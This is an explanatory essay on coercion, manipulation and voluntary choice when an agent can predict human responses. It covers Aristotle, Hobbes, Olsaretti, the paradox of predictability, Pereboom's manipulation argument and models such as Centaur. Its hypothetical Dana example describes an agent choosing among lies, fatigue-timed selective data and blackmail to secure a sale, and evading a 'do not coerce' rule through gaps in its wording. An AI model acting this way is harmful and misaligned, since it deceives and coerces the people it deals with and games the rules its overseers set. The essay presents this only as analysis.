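# Coercion and voluntariness when human choices are modeled as predictable mechanisms

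## What are coercion, manipulation and voluntary choice, and why does prediction trouble them?

People ordinarily distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation as ways of getting someone to act. Persuasion gives a person reasons to assess. Coercion uses a threat or, on some accounts, force. Manipulation includes much of what falls between the two, such as flattery and well-timed half-truths, though philosophers dispute its definition. People also distinguish choices that are voluntary from those that are not. A voluntary choice counts as the person's own, so it can bind her to a contract, permit a surgeon to operate on her or leave her open to blame. People usually assume that the two distinctions roughly match, so that a choice is voluntary if it follows honest persuasion but not if it is made at gunpoint.

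We normally apply both distinctions to people who guess at each other's reactions, often badly. Suppose instead that an agent models a person as a mechanism, can forecast her response to each thing it might say or do, and acts to get the response it wants. Reasons, lies and threats are then all inputs with known outputs. Do the distinctions still mark real differences between them, and if so, what are they?

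### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the ordinary meanings with two characters, Tonya and Irving. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He tries to persuade her with reasons and fails, but he is unwilling to use force. He might still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. He might also let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she goes her own way. People would commonly call any of these tactics manipulation, and several have familiar names, such as guilt trip, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. But if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation. Emotional blackmail is also close to coercion, because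 it attaches a penalty to refusal.

Many influences are neither persuasion nor coercion, and some of them look innocent. This makes it hard to define manipulation as everything that is left over. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients accept it more often when they hear "90% survival" than when they hear "10% fatality". If all such influences were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, only rational persuasion would be permissible, which few people believe. The rival definitions need a separate discussion. Philosophers of free will also use "manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of someone's mind, by brain surgery or brainwashing, which is more drastic than anything Irving does. They use such cases to argue that determinism removes freedom too.

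The standard case of coercion is a robber who points a gun at a bank manager and demands that she open the safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, coercion is both a technique that the robber uses and a kind of reason that the manager has for complying. Most philosophers use the term in a narrow sense that excludes disapproval and wheedling. Until the late 1960s, the mainstream view was that coercion consisted of force, violence and threats of either.

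Force and threats work differently, however. The philosopher J. R. Lucas defined force in 1966 by what happens to a man however recalcitrant he is. Guards who carry a prisoner to a cell need nothing from his will. The robber needs the manager to turn the key, so he has to predict that she will prefer turning it to being shot. A threat therefore depends on a forecast of the victim's choice in a way that a locked door does not. (Whether a given proposal is a threat at all depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares it, and that is a later question.)

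### Acting from fear

If the manager chooses to turn the key, is her choice voluntary? In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an act "compulsory" only when its moving principle lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind or a gang of captors carries a man off. He finds it harder to classify the act of a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, or of a man who does something base because a tyrant holds his parents and children. Nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, but any sensible man would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed but closer to voluntary, because an act must be judged at the moment it is done, and at that moment the captain moves his own limbs and could refrain.

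Aristotle treats praise and blame as a further question. He allows pardon for someone who does wrong under pressure that no one could withstand, but he thinks a person should die rather than do certain things, and he finds the grounds that "forced" Alcmaeon to kill his mother absurd. He also denies that attraction is compulsion. People do everything for the sake of pleasant and noble objects, so if those objects compelled them from outside, every act would be compulsory. Ignorance can also make an act involuntary. Someone who gives a friend a drink to save him, but kills him, acts involuntarily if he did not know what the cup held and later regrets it. People who act on lies can clearly fall into this category too.

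Thomas Aquinas took up the storm example and went further. In *Whether fear causes involuntariness simply?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he argues that what a person does from fear is voluntary without qualification, and involuntary only in a certain respect. Acts happen in particular circumstances, and in the storm the captain wants to throw the cargo overboard to stay afloat. He is reluctant only about the act considered apart from the storm, which is not the act he is actually performing. Someone acting from fear wills the act for the sake of something else, whereas under compulsion proper the will contributes nothing.

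Thomas Hobbes went further. "Fear and liberty are consistent," he wrote in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that the man who throws his goods into the sea does it very willingly and could refuse, and that the debtor who pays only because he fears prison could also refuse. He therefore held that agreements extorted by fear are valid. This follows if only an external obstacle to doing what one wills can make an act involuntary, though many readers will balk at the conclusion.

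### Having no acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a more recent account of what the gunpoint choice lacks. She holds that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) sets out the parts of this test. Acceptability is objective, so an alternative that would leave someone without food, water or shelter is unacceptable whatever she thinks of it. Her beliefs matter in determining which options she thought she had. Her belief that she has no acceptable alternative must also be the reason for her choice, so a worker whose only alternative is starvation still takes a job voluntarily if she would have taken it with decent alternatives available.

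*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) reports two of Olsaretti's cases that separate voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave and is free to, since nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the journey. Wendy lives in a city behind a fence that she cannot cross. She is content there and stays voluntarily, even though she is not free to leave.

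Colburn adds two examples of bank managers to show how much voluntariness depends on belief. Hilda opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded. It is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. Grace, who has heard about Hilda, thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though this time the gun is loaded and refusing would have killed her. Anyone who controls what a person believes about her options can therefore affect whether she chooses voluntarily, without changing the options themselves.

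A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may jump in because no other course is morally acceptable. The test would count this rescue as non-voluntary, which is odd. Colburn therefore counts only prudential harm, meaning serious damage to the person herself or to those whose welfare she takes as her own. In her reply, also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts his point about belief but rejects this change, arguing that the moral character of the options should be able to matter too. Bornschein separately objects that if voluntariness in this sense were a condition of enforceable contracts, very poor people could make hardly any, which would leave them worse off.

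Olsaretti's test implies that the captain jettisons his cargo non-voluntarily, while Hobbes holds that he acts freely. They may disagree partly about what the concept of voluntariness is for. Olsaretti distinguishes her sense of "voluntary" from one she takes from Bernard Williams, in which an act is voluntary if it is intentional and results from whatever deliberation the agent went through. The captain's act is clearly voluntary in Williams's sense. The act is his, so we can ask whether he did well, but it may still be unfair to make him bear the loss. Colburn doubts that these two kinds of responsibility are clear enough to rely on.

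*The concept of voluntary consent* offers a rival account from bioethics, in which an action is voluntary if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences. This account covers both lies and threats. But applying it requires knowing which influences control a person, and an agent with perfect forecasts might seem to control everyone it speaks to.

### Determinism, compatibilism and incompatibilism

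Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature logically entail everything that happens later. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the complete state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that Ted goes to the fridge for a beer during a football game. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in nature and was certain of everything past and future. Determinism is different from predictability, though Laplace's image makes them easy to confuse. Even in a deterministic world, it might be impossible for any finite predictor to calculate the future, and parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable.

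Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Hobbes, the classical example, thought that anyone who could see how all causes connect would see that every voluntary act is necessary. He held that these acts were still voluntary, because a free person is one who finds no obstacle to doing what he has the will to do. Classical compatibilists can thus distinguish free acts from compelled ones in a deterministic world. A known weakness of this simple definition is that it can count people as free when they hardly seem so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a person in the grip of hallucinations, who may do just what she wants, unhindered. Later versions add further conditions, such as reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. In PhilPeople's survey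 of philosophers, *Free will* (2020), 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. One argument for it is that a free agent could have done otherwise, but determinism allows only one future. Another is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her acts, but if determinism is true, conditions that existed before her birth were sufficient for everything she does. Incompatibilists need not deny free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains that hard determinists accept determinism and so deny free will, while libertarians (unrelated to the political kind) believe in free will and so reject determinism. In the same survey, 19% favoured libertarianism and 11% favoured the view that there is no free will.

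### The Dana example

Suppose an agent wants a woman called Dana to sell her flat. It has a response model of her, which gives, for each action the agent might take, the probability that she will sell. Dana, the agent and the figures are invented.

| What the agent does | Probability that Dana sells |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Gives her full and accurate price data | 35% |
| Gives her true data, selected for effect and timed for when she is tired | 70% |
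| Gives her a false report that prices will fall | 80% |
| Threatens to publish her private messages | 95% |
| Gives her a sound argument fitted exactly to her | 99% |

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that Dana sells if the agent does *a*. An agent that cares only about the sale picks the act with the highest *p*(*a*). Most readers will want to distinguish the acts by more than their probabilities. The full price data looks like persuasion, and the threat looks like coercion. The false report is a lie, and many people would call it manipulation. The selected data is harder to classify because every figure in it is true. The fitted argument is even harder to classify because it is sound, as the best persuasion should be, yet it leaves only one chance in a hundred that she keeps the flat.

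The probabilities in the second column don't correspond to any of these labels, and no cut-off would make them do so. A rule that forbade every act above 90% would forbid the sound argument along with the threat. Anyone who allowed the sound argument because of its probability would have to explain why 99% is acceptable and 95% is not. Measuring how far each act raises the probability above 20% doesn't help, because the acts stay in the same order. The agent could also account for drawbacks, such as the risk of arrest for blackmail, and the threat might then rank lower. But the agent would be treating that risk like the fare for a long taxi ride, and a threat with small enough drawbacks would move back up the ranking.

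The first column contains the missing information, in the words "false" and "threatens", because a human wrote it. A predictor needs only a description that distinguishes one act from another, such as a string of text. Whether the report is false depends on the housing market, and whether a message is a threat depends partly on what will happen to Dana if she refuses. Theories of voluntariness also depend on facts about her that the probabilities leave out. For Hobbes, her sale under the threat is a free act. On Olsaretti's test, whether that sale is voluntary depends on how much damage publication would do and whether Dana sells because of it. The sale that follows the lie may well count as voluntary on the same test, provided Dana thinks she could tolerably keep the flat and take the loss.

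Something must be added to the response model to recover the distinctions, and each of the later questions tests a candidate. It may matter where Dana's choice comes from, whether the agent would change its approach if she began to waver, or how an influence engages her reasoning. It may also matter how the agent's proposal compares with what she could otherwise expect or is owed, whether she could have resisted, whether the influence changed what she wants, or whether she could have agreed to this treatment had she known of it.

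An agent under a rule such as "do not coerce" must decide what the rule forbids before it acts. If it takes the rule to forbid only threats, it drops the threat and uses the fitted argument. If no such argument exists, it tells the lie, and if another rule forbids falsehoods, it waits until Dana is tired and shows her the selected data. Under each prohibition, the agent chooses the most effective act that the wording doesn't cover. A human salesman under the same rules might do the same, but he would find fewer of the gaps because his forecasts are worse.

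Designers of AI agents already face a version of this problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty specialists. Its definitions are close to the ordinary ones: coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion openly appeals to conscious deliberation, and manipulation covertly undermines decision-making. It finds that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents. In its example, one agent nudges a user to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk, and another gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirement. The first agent may be serving her and the second exploiting her, even if she is equally likely to stand up in both cases.

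## Does being predictable make a choice less free?

The agent in the Dana example can forecast what Dana will do, and many people suspect that this alone makes her choice less free. They are mixing up three things. Her choice may be determined. It may be predictable in principle, meaning that some possible predictor could work it out in advance. And someone may actually have predicted it. A friend who knows Dana well can predict that she will refuse an olive, whether or not determinism is true.

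### Laplace's predictor and the light-cone limit

Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that Laplace's intelligence could not exist inside a universe with laws like ours, even a deterministic one. Such an intelligence would derive every later state of the universe from one complete state and the laws, which determinism seems to allow at least in principle. The obstacle is the speed of light. Only things in an event's "backward light cone" can have influenced it. The cone contains everything that happened early enough, or close enough, for a signal at light speed to have reached the event. A predictor can know at most what lies in her own backward light cone when she makes her forecast. The event she is forecasting happens later, so signals from further away have time to reach it, and some of its causes may be things she could not have known about.

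Suppose you line up dominoes so that the last one falls 500 seconds after the first and trips a switch that lights a sign. You know everything about the dominoes. Just as you push the first one, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches the Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. No instrument could have warned you when you pushed. Longer periods allow more such surprises. Deery and Nahmias imagine someone trying to ensure, thirty years ahead, that a man will steal a wallet. A message from a civilisation thirty light years away might arrive that day and keep him at home watching the news.

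Deery and Nahmias are replying to arguments by Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele, discussed in the next section, in which a manipulator fixes a person's decision decades in advance. The limit does little to protect Dana, because it rules out only certainty and her agent works with probabilities. For a sale next week, nearly all the causes the agent can't yet know about lie off the Earth, and few of them affect the market for flats. Deery and Nahmias accept that near-term forecasts can be good, and that the limit doesn't stop a manipulator who keeps watching and adjusting.

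### Defying the forecast

Even a predictor with all the relevant information can fail if the person hears the forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that this reveals an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) describes a case in which someone who claims to know all the laws and the initial conditions tells you what you are about to do, but your policy is to do the opposite. Most people think they could adopt this policy and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

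*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2010) sets out the problem. Before a referendum, a predictor must write down a forecast, *P*, of whether a voter's choice, *A*, will be 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if *P* = *A*. But the voter sees the forecast and always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

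Defying a revealed prediction doesn't require free will. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device anyone could build, with a red and a green light, that takes in a forecast of which light it will turn on and turns on the other. The predictor doesn't lack information either. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it finds no prediction that would stay true once the voter read it. It can then work out that the voter will choose 1, but it can't write 1 on the slip, because the voter would then choose 0.

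Rummens and Cuypers trace the trouble to the fact that the forecast is itself an event in the world. If determinism is true, the initial state of the universe, *U*₀, fixes both the forecast and the vote:

*P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀)

These two equations already determine both unknowns. A predictor inside the universe also needs a third equation, *P* = *A*, to hold, and nothing guarantees that it will. An observer outside the universe can set her forecast, *P*\*, equal to *A*, because *P*\* is not one of the events that *U*₀ fixes. On their view, the facts do imply what the voter will do, and Scriven was wrong to conclude otherwise. A predictor who kept the slip in his pocket could get it right.

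They conclude that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. Even a simple machine can defy forecasts, so defying them isn't enough to make someone free. And if someone correctly predicts that I will help my neighbour mend his shed tomorrow, and I see no good reason not to, the forecast doesn't make me less free. They suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control", which is more useful than automatic defiance. A person who hears a forecast can go along with it or reject it depending on what else she learns, for instance that the forecaster means to manipulate her. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) denies that the paradox supports compatibilism. He seems right at least that a person can defy a forecast and still have been determined to defy it.

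The important condition for Dana is that the predictor reveals the forecast, which her agent doesn't have to do. The agent could also treat telling her as another row in the table of possible acts, with its own probability of a sale. If Dana, like the voter, always did the opposite of what she heard, the agent could get her to sell her flat by telling her she would keep it. A person who defies every forecast is as easy to direct as one who obeys them all. Take-it-or-leave-it control would serve her better, but only if she could find out what the agent was doing.

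### How people judge a predicted choice

In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris imagined scientists who can read a person's decisions from her brain before she is aware of them, and used the case to argue that free will is an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, tested whether other people draw that conclusion. They gave students a story about Jill, who agrees to wear a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of them. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. They cannot change anything in her brain. On election day, they predict that she will decide to vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she votes for both.

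Of 147 students, 122 passed the checks on whether they had read properly. Among these, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed. Most (80%) thought such technology was possible, so they weren't dismissing the story as fantasy. The students who did see a threat to free will also tended to think the scanner would show that people's beliefs, desires and reasons have no effect on what they do. Nahmias and Thompson infer that people worry when something other than a person's reasons seems to produce her behaviour, and that most people don't think prediction alone suggests this.

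A second version of the story, with 166 participants, supports this reading. In this version, the scientists could also alter Jill's brain activity, and they did so to change one of her two votes. About 80% of participants said she lacked free will in the altered vote. The scientists' power to intervene also affected judgements of the vote they left alone. 74% said she cast it freely, compared with 91% when the scientists could only predict.

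Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that such answers show people to be comfortable with perfect prediction. They suspected that people assume free choices are undetermined, and that judging Jill free on this basis leads them to misread the story. They took their text from a closely related paper by Nahmias and two other colleagues, and randomly assigned online participants to read about either prediction or manipulation. Of the 102 participants they analysed, 94% of those who read about prediction said that Jill chose freely, and 100% of those who read about manipulation said that she did not. These results agree with the earlier ones, but Rose and colleagues also asked whether Jill could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity had occurred. Among those who had said she chose freely,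 69% said that she could, although this is impossible if the scanner is perfect. In the same group, 60% contradicted the story on all three questions of this kind, even though the text stayed on the screen while they answered. In a second experiment, a statistical analysis was consistent with judgements of free will causing the misreading, and did not support the reverse.

This is a serious objection to reading the 91% as comfort with perfect prediction. A compatibilist might reply that "could have voted otherwise" only means that Jill would have voted otherwise if she had had different reasons, which is true in the story. That reply does not easily explain the result of a later experiment in the same paper, in which Jill presses a button with her left hand. Participants tended to agree that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still have decided to use the right hand.

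However, people can affirm free will without misreading the story in quite this way. In an earlier button-pressing experiment, 97% affirmed Jill's free will when scientists predicted her choice, and 94% denied it when they manipulated her choice. Yet similar minorities of those who affirmed it (24%) and those who denied it (29%) said that she could have used her other hand after the brain activity occurred. The groups differed more on whether she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision, with 62% of the first group and 28% of the second saying she could. The scientists' interference itself seems to matter to people, though no experiment so far cleanly separates its effect from that of believing Jill could have done otherwise.

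### Believing that one has been predicted

Jill's scientists keep their forecasts to themselves, and she votes as she would have voted anyway. People who know that someone has predicted their choice may choose differently. Experimenters have studied this with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding a small, certain sum. Beforehand, a predictor put a larger sum in the closed box only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both boxes always pays more than taking just the closed one. But if the predictor is reliable, people who take only the closed box usually leave with more money.

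Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies of this kind with 1,305 people. The open box held $1 and the closed box held $3 or nothing. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only the closed box when told that an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when told that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42–45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random generator. None of the studies used a real prediction. In the first, the supposed AI always "predicted" one box, so everyone who took only the closed box gave up a dollar they could also have taken.

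Were they making a mistake? Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice one makes. Someone who treats her choice as evidence of the prediction will expect 3*q* dollars from one box and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) from two, so one box looks better only if *q* is above two thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. People who took one box and people who took two gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain why they chose differently.

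Predictions attributed to humans have this effect too. In the third study, which used everyday stories such as whether to attend another job interview, participants made the one-box type of choice in 37% of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction. The effect also persisted with experience. In the fourth study, participants played five rounds against an "AI" that always predicted two boxes, and 31% still took one box in the last round. The experimenters lied about the predictor, but nobody threatened the participants or lied to them about the rules of payment, and all of them were free to take both boxes. A claim to have predicted someone's choice can evidently influence that choice even when the claim is false.

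### How well models predict individual choices

Present systems are far from Jill's scanner. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Nature published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz and colleagues tested the model on people whose choices it had not seen in training, scoring it by the probability it gave to what each person actually did. Its average score, −ln *p*, was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−0.44</sup>, or about 64%. Models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56, or about 57%. Centaur did better than these specialised models in all but one experiment, but 64% is still far from certainty, even though the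 model had the person's earlier choices in the same experiment to use for each forecast.

Critics dispute what Centaur has learned. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that it predicts a person's next choice well but behaves unlike people when it generates a whole run of choices by itself. A specialised model also predicted people better on a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) replaced the questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept picking the answers that had been right for the original questions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares this to a student who has over-prepared for an exam and can guess the answers without understanding the questions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing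 any mechanism of thought. That objection matters to psychologists, but an agent trying to get Dana's flat only needs to predict her behaviour. Liu and Ding's result matters more for the agent, because its proposals to Dana will not look like questions from old experiments.

Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that are given one person's answers to many questions and used to predict her answers to new ones. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency when she retakes the questions, typically two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews and surveys reached 86% on this scale. Twins built from more than 500 answers per person were right 72% of the time, about 88% of the retest benchmark, which implies that people matched their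 own earlier answers about 82% of the time. A twin could exceed this benchmark. If someone gives one of two answers 80% of the time, she agrees with herself in only 68% of retests, but a twin that always predicted her usual answer would be right 80% of the time.

A digital twin can also score well by predicting what people in general would say, since the most common answer is often right. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many of them gave answers close to those expected of an average person, with GPT-4 a limited exception. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that giving models people's survey histories helped them match the distribution of a group's answers, but they remained limited at predicting individuals. They did worst on subjective questions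 and unusual respondents.

A harder test is to predict what someone will do in one kind of situation from what she did in another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several different tasks, and trained a model to carry information about a person from one task to another. When the model predicted choices about risk and delay from a different category of task, it gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 49%, compared with 45% for Centaur and 48% for an ordinary language model without this training. For social choices, such as how to share money, the figures were 31% for the new model and 30% for Centaur. (Some tasks offer more than two options, so 50% is not the chance level.) The gains depend on having the right person's data, so the model has learned a little that is specific to each person.

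Many of these studies used models well behind the best now available, so the figures will probably rise. The studies also measure something narrower than what the agent's response model has to do, which is predict Dana's reaction to each of several things the agent might do. A company dealing with ten thousand owners doesn't need to predict how each one will react. If it knows that one letter persuades 30% of them and another persuades 40%, it can send the second.

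### What prediction alone threatens

If the agent forecasts Dana's decision but tells nobody and does nothing with the result, she has the same options, beliefs and reasons as she would have had without the forecast. Her choice is just as voluntary on Olsaretti's test, and neither Aristotle nor Hobbes would find any new outside force or obstacle. An incompatibilist may say that she is unfree because determinism is true, but then she was already unfree before the forecast. A long run of perfect forecasts might be evidence for determinism, but forecasts that are right 64% or even 99% of the time are hardly evidence for it.

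The forecast does give the agent power over Dana, if it can act on what it learns. This may be why fewer people called Jill's vote free when the scientists could have altered it and didn't. If only the actual causes of a choice matter, the people who didn't call it free were wrong, because her untouched vote came about just as it did in the original story. Perhaps they thought a choice is less one's own when somebody else could have overruled it, or perhaps they didn't trust the scientists. Dana has more reason for distrust, since her agent uses its forecasts to decide what she will see and hear. This is so even when it leaves her alone. An agent trying to get her to keep the flat would do nothing because its model gives doing nothing the lowest chance of a sale.

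## If all choices are caused, are manipulated choices any different?

An agent that acts on its forecasts becomes one of the causes of what Dana does. But if determinism is true, her choice would have had sufficient causes long before her birth even if the agent had left her alone. Why should it matter that one cause is an agent that wants her to sell? Most philosophers who raise this question want to show that ordinary people in a deterministic world are no freer than victims of manipulation. One could also argue the reverse, that if ordinary causes leave a choice free, perhaps manipulation does too.

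### What compatibilists require

Compatibilists have to say which causes of an act leave it free. Harry Frankfurt requires that a person identify with the desire that moves her. A smoker who wants a cigarette, but wishes she didn't, fails this test when she lights one. R. Jay Wallace requires that a person be able to understand moral reasons and regulate her conduct by them. *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (Demetriou, 2010) lists these alongside two traditional conditions associated with David Hume: the act should fit the person's character, and it should not come from an irresistible desire.

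In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer summarises another account, which he developed with Mark Ravizza. It concerns the "mechanism" that produces an act, usually ordinary practical reasoning. The mechanism must be reasons-responsive, meaning that a person using it would regularly recognise reasons to do something else and would act on at least some of them. She must also have made the mechanism her own over time, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. She must base both views on the evidence.

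None of these conditions requires that the person could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature, so she can meet them all in a deterministic world. It seems she can also meet them when somebody else has arranged for her to do so.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom built his four-case argument on that possibility. In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He is often selfish, but he restrains himself for moral reasons when he has less to gain. He is content with the desire he acts on, he could resist it in other circumstances, and he would have spared White if his reasons had been different enough. Pereboom asks whether Plum is responsible in the sense of "basic desert", which means he would deserve blame simply because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming him did any good.

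Case 1 exists in two versions. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) reports that in the 2001 version, neuroscientists created Plum and can control him by a kind of radio. They press a series of buttons just before he reasons about White, and directly produce his every state from moment to moment. Several critics objected that someone in this condition isn't really reasoning or acting at all. If so, we can learn nothing from his innocence about people who do reason.

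In the 2014 version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning more egoistic, and they know it will lead him to decide to kill White, which he would not have decided otherwise. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the effect to that of bad news or a disgusting smell, which can make someone behave worse without stopping him from being an agent.

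He also answers the suspicion that Plum's egoism is now irresistible. Suppose the neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of egoism are the least that will produce the decision to kill White, and they induce exactly 15. If Plum had heard of an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have required 16 units, so with 15 he would have let White live. He still responds to reasons, yet the outcome is certain in the circumstances he actually faces. Dana's agent does something similar, though with a less certain outcome, when it waits until she is tired enough for the selected data to sway her decision.

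The other cases move step by step towards ordinary life. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* gives their 2014 wording. In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, intending him to one day reason his way to killing White. In Case 3, his community instead trained him to be this selfish before he was old enough to prevent it. In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same murder.

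Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, sets out the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Plum is not blameworthy in Case 1.
2. The four cases do not differ in any way that matters to his responsibility.
3. So he is not blameworthy in any of them.
4. So compatibilism is false, because Case 4 is just ordinary determinism.

Pereboom defends the second step by comparing neighbouring cases. It would be arbitrary to say that Plum becomes responsible once enough years separate the programming from the murder. Training a child also resembles programming him slowly. In Case 4, unlike Case 3, no other people bring about the decision, but Pereboom thinks this makes no difference either. If a machine with no designer came into being by chance and did the neuroscientists' work, Plum would seem no more responsible. Pereboom concludes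 that the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.

Matheson thinks the machine is crucial to Pereboom's argument. Without it, a critic can say that we excuse Plum because other people used him, and that this excuse doesn't apply in Case 4. If we also excuse the machine's victim, the critic needs another explanation, and Pereboom can reach his conclusion without appealing to the best explanation.

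Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves from manipulation to ordinary determinism in a single step. Cyr describes the case in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws. (A predictor inside the universe could not know this, because of the light-cone limit.) She uses this knowledge to assemble, atom by atom, a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie. Ernie will be ideally self-controlled, and in thirty years he will deliberate rationally, judge it best to do what Diana needs, and do it.

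Mele's first premise is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of the way Diana produced his zygote. The second is that his zygote's origin does not differ in any relevant way from that of any other human zygote in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, determinism rules out freedom and responsibility. Mele is undecided about the first. The case is awkward for many compatibilists because Diana finishes her work before Ernie exists, so she never tampers with an existing person.

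### Accepting that Plum is responsible

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), a survey of the debate, sorts most replies to manipulation cases into two groups. Hard-line replies hold that the manipulated person is responsible. Soft-line replies hold that he differs in some relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic world. Many compatibilists take a hard line on one case and a soft line on another.

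Frankfurt takes a hard line on nearly all manipulation cases, because he thinks only what goes on in a person's head around the time of the act matters. Michael McKenna's 2008 reply reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she has no decisive reason to deny it in Case 1 either. Pereboom answers, in Caruso's summary, that an open-minded person should still be looking for considerations that would settle the matter. Her reaction to Case 1 may be one of them.

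Both sides agree that the cases must be judged alike, so they disagree about which case gives better evidence. Pereboom is right that people commonly excuse victims of direct manipulation. But in the experiments about Jill, most participants called her vote unfree only if neuroscientists had altered it, not if they had just predicted it. This suggests that many people see a difference between the cases that Pereboom and McKenna do not.

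McKenna distrusts reactions to such remote cases because our intuitions developed along with ordinary practices. He prefers cases of real people who have changed radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. But parents and converts usually played some part in what happened to them. Moore (2024) gives a better example in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*. A child watches helplessly as a parent slowly dies of cancer, and the experience shapes her adult character, for which we still hold her responsible.

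Moore nevertheless rejects the hard line. He imagines a scientist who makes Plum's arm shoot White when Plum has no desire to kill her. Everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible for that. Moore then moves the intervention back along the causal chain, one step at a time, until the scientist is manipulating Plum's brain. He thinks Plum is innocent in every case. A compatibilist can reply that the cases differ in an important way once Plum's own desires and deliberation begin to contribute. For Aristotle, an act stops being compulsory at that point.

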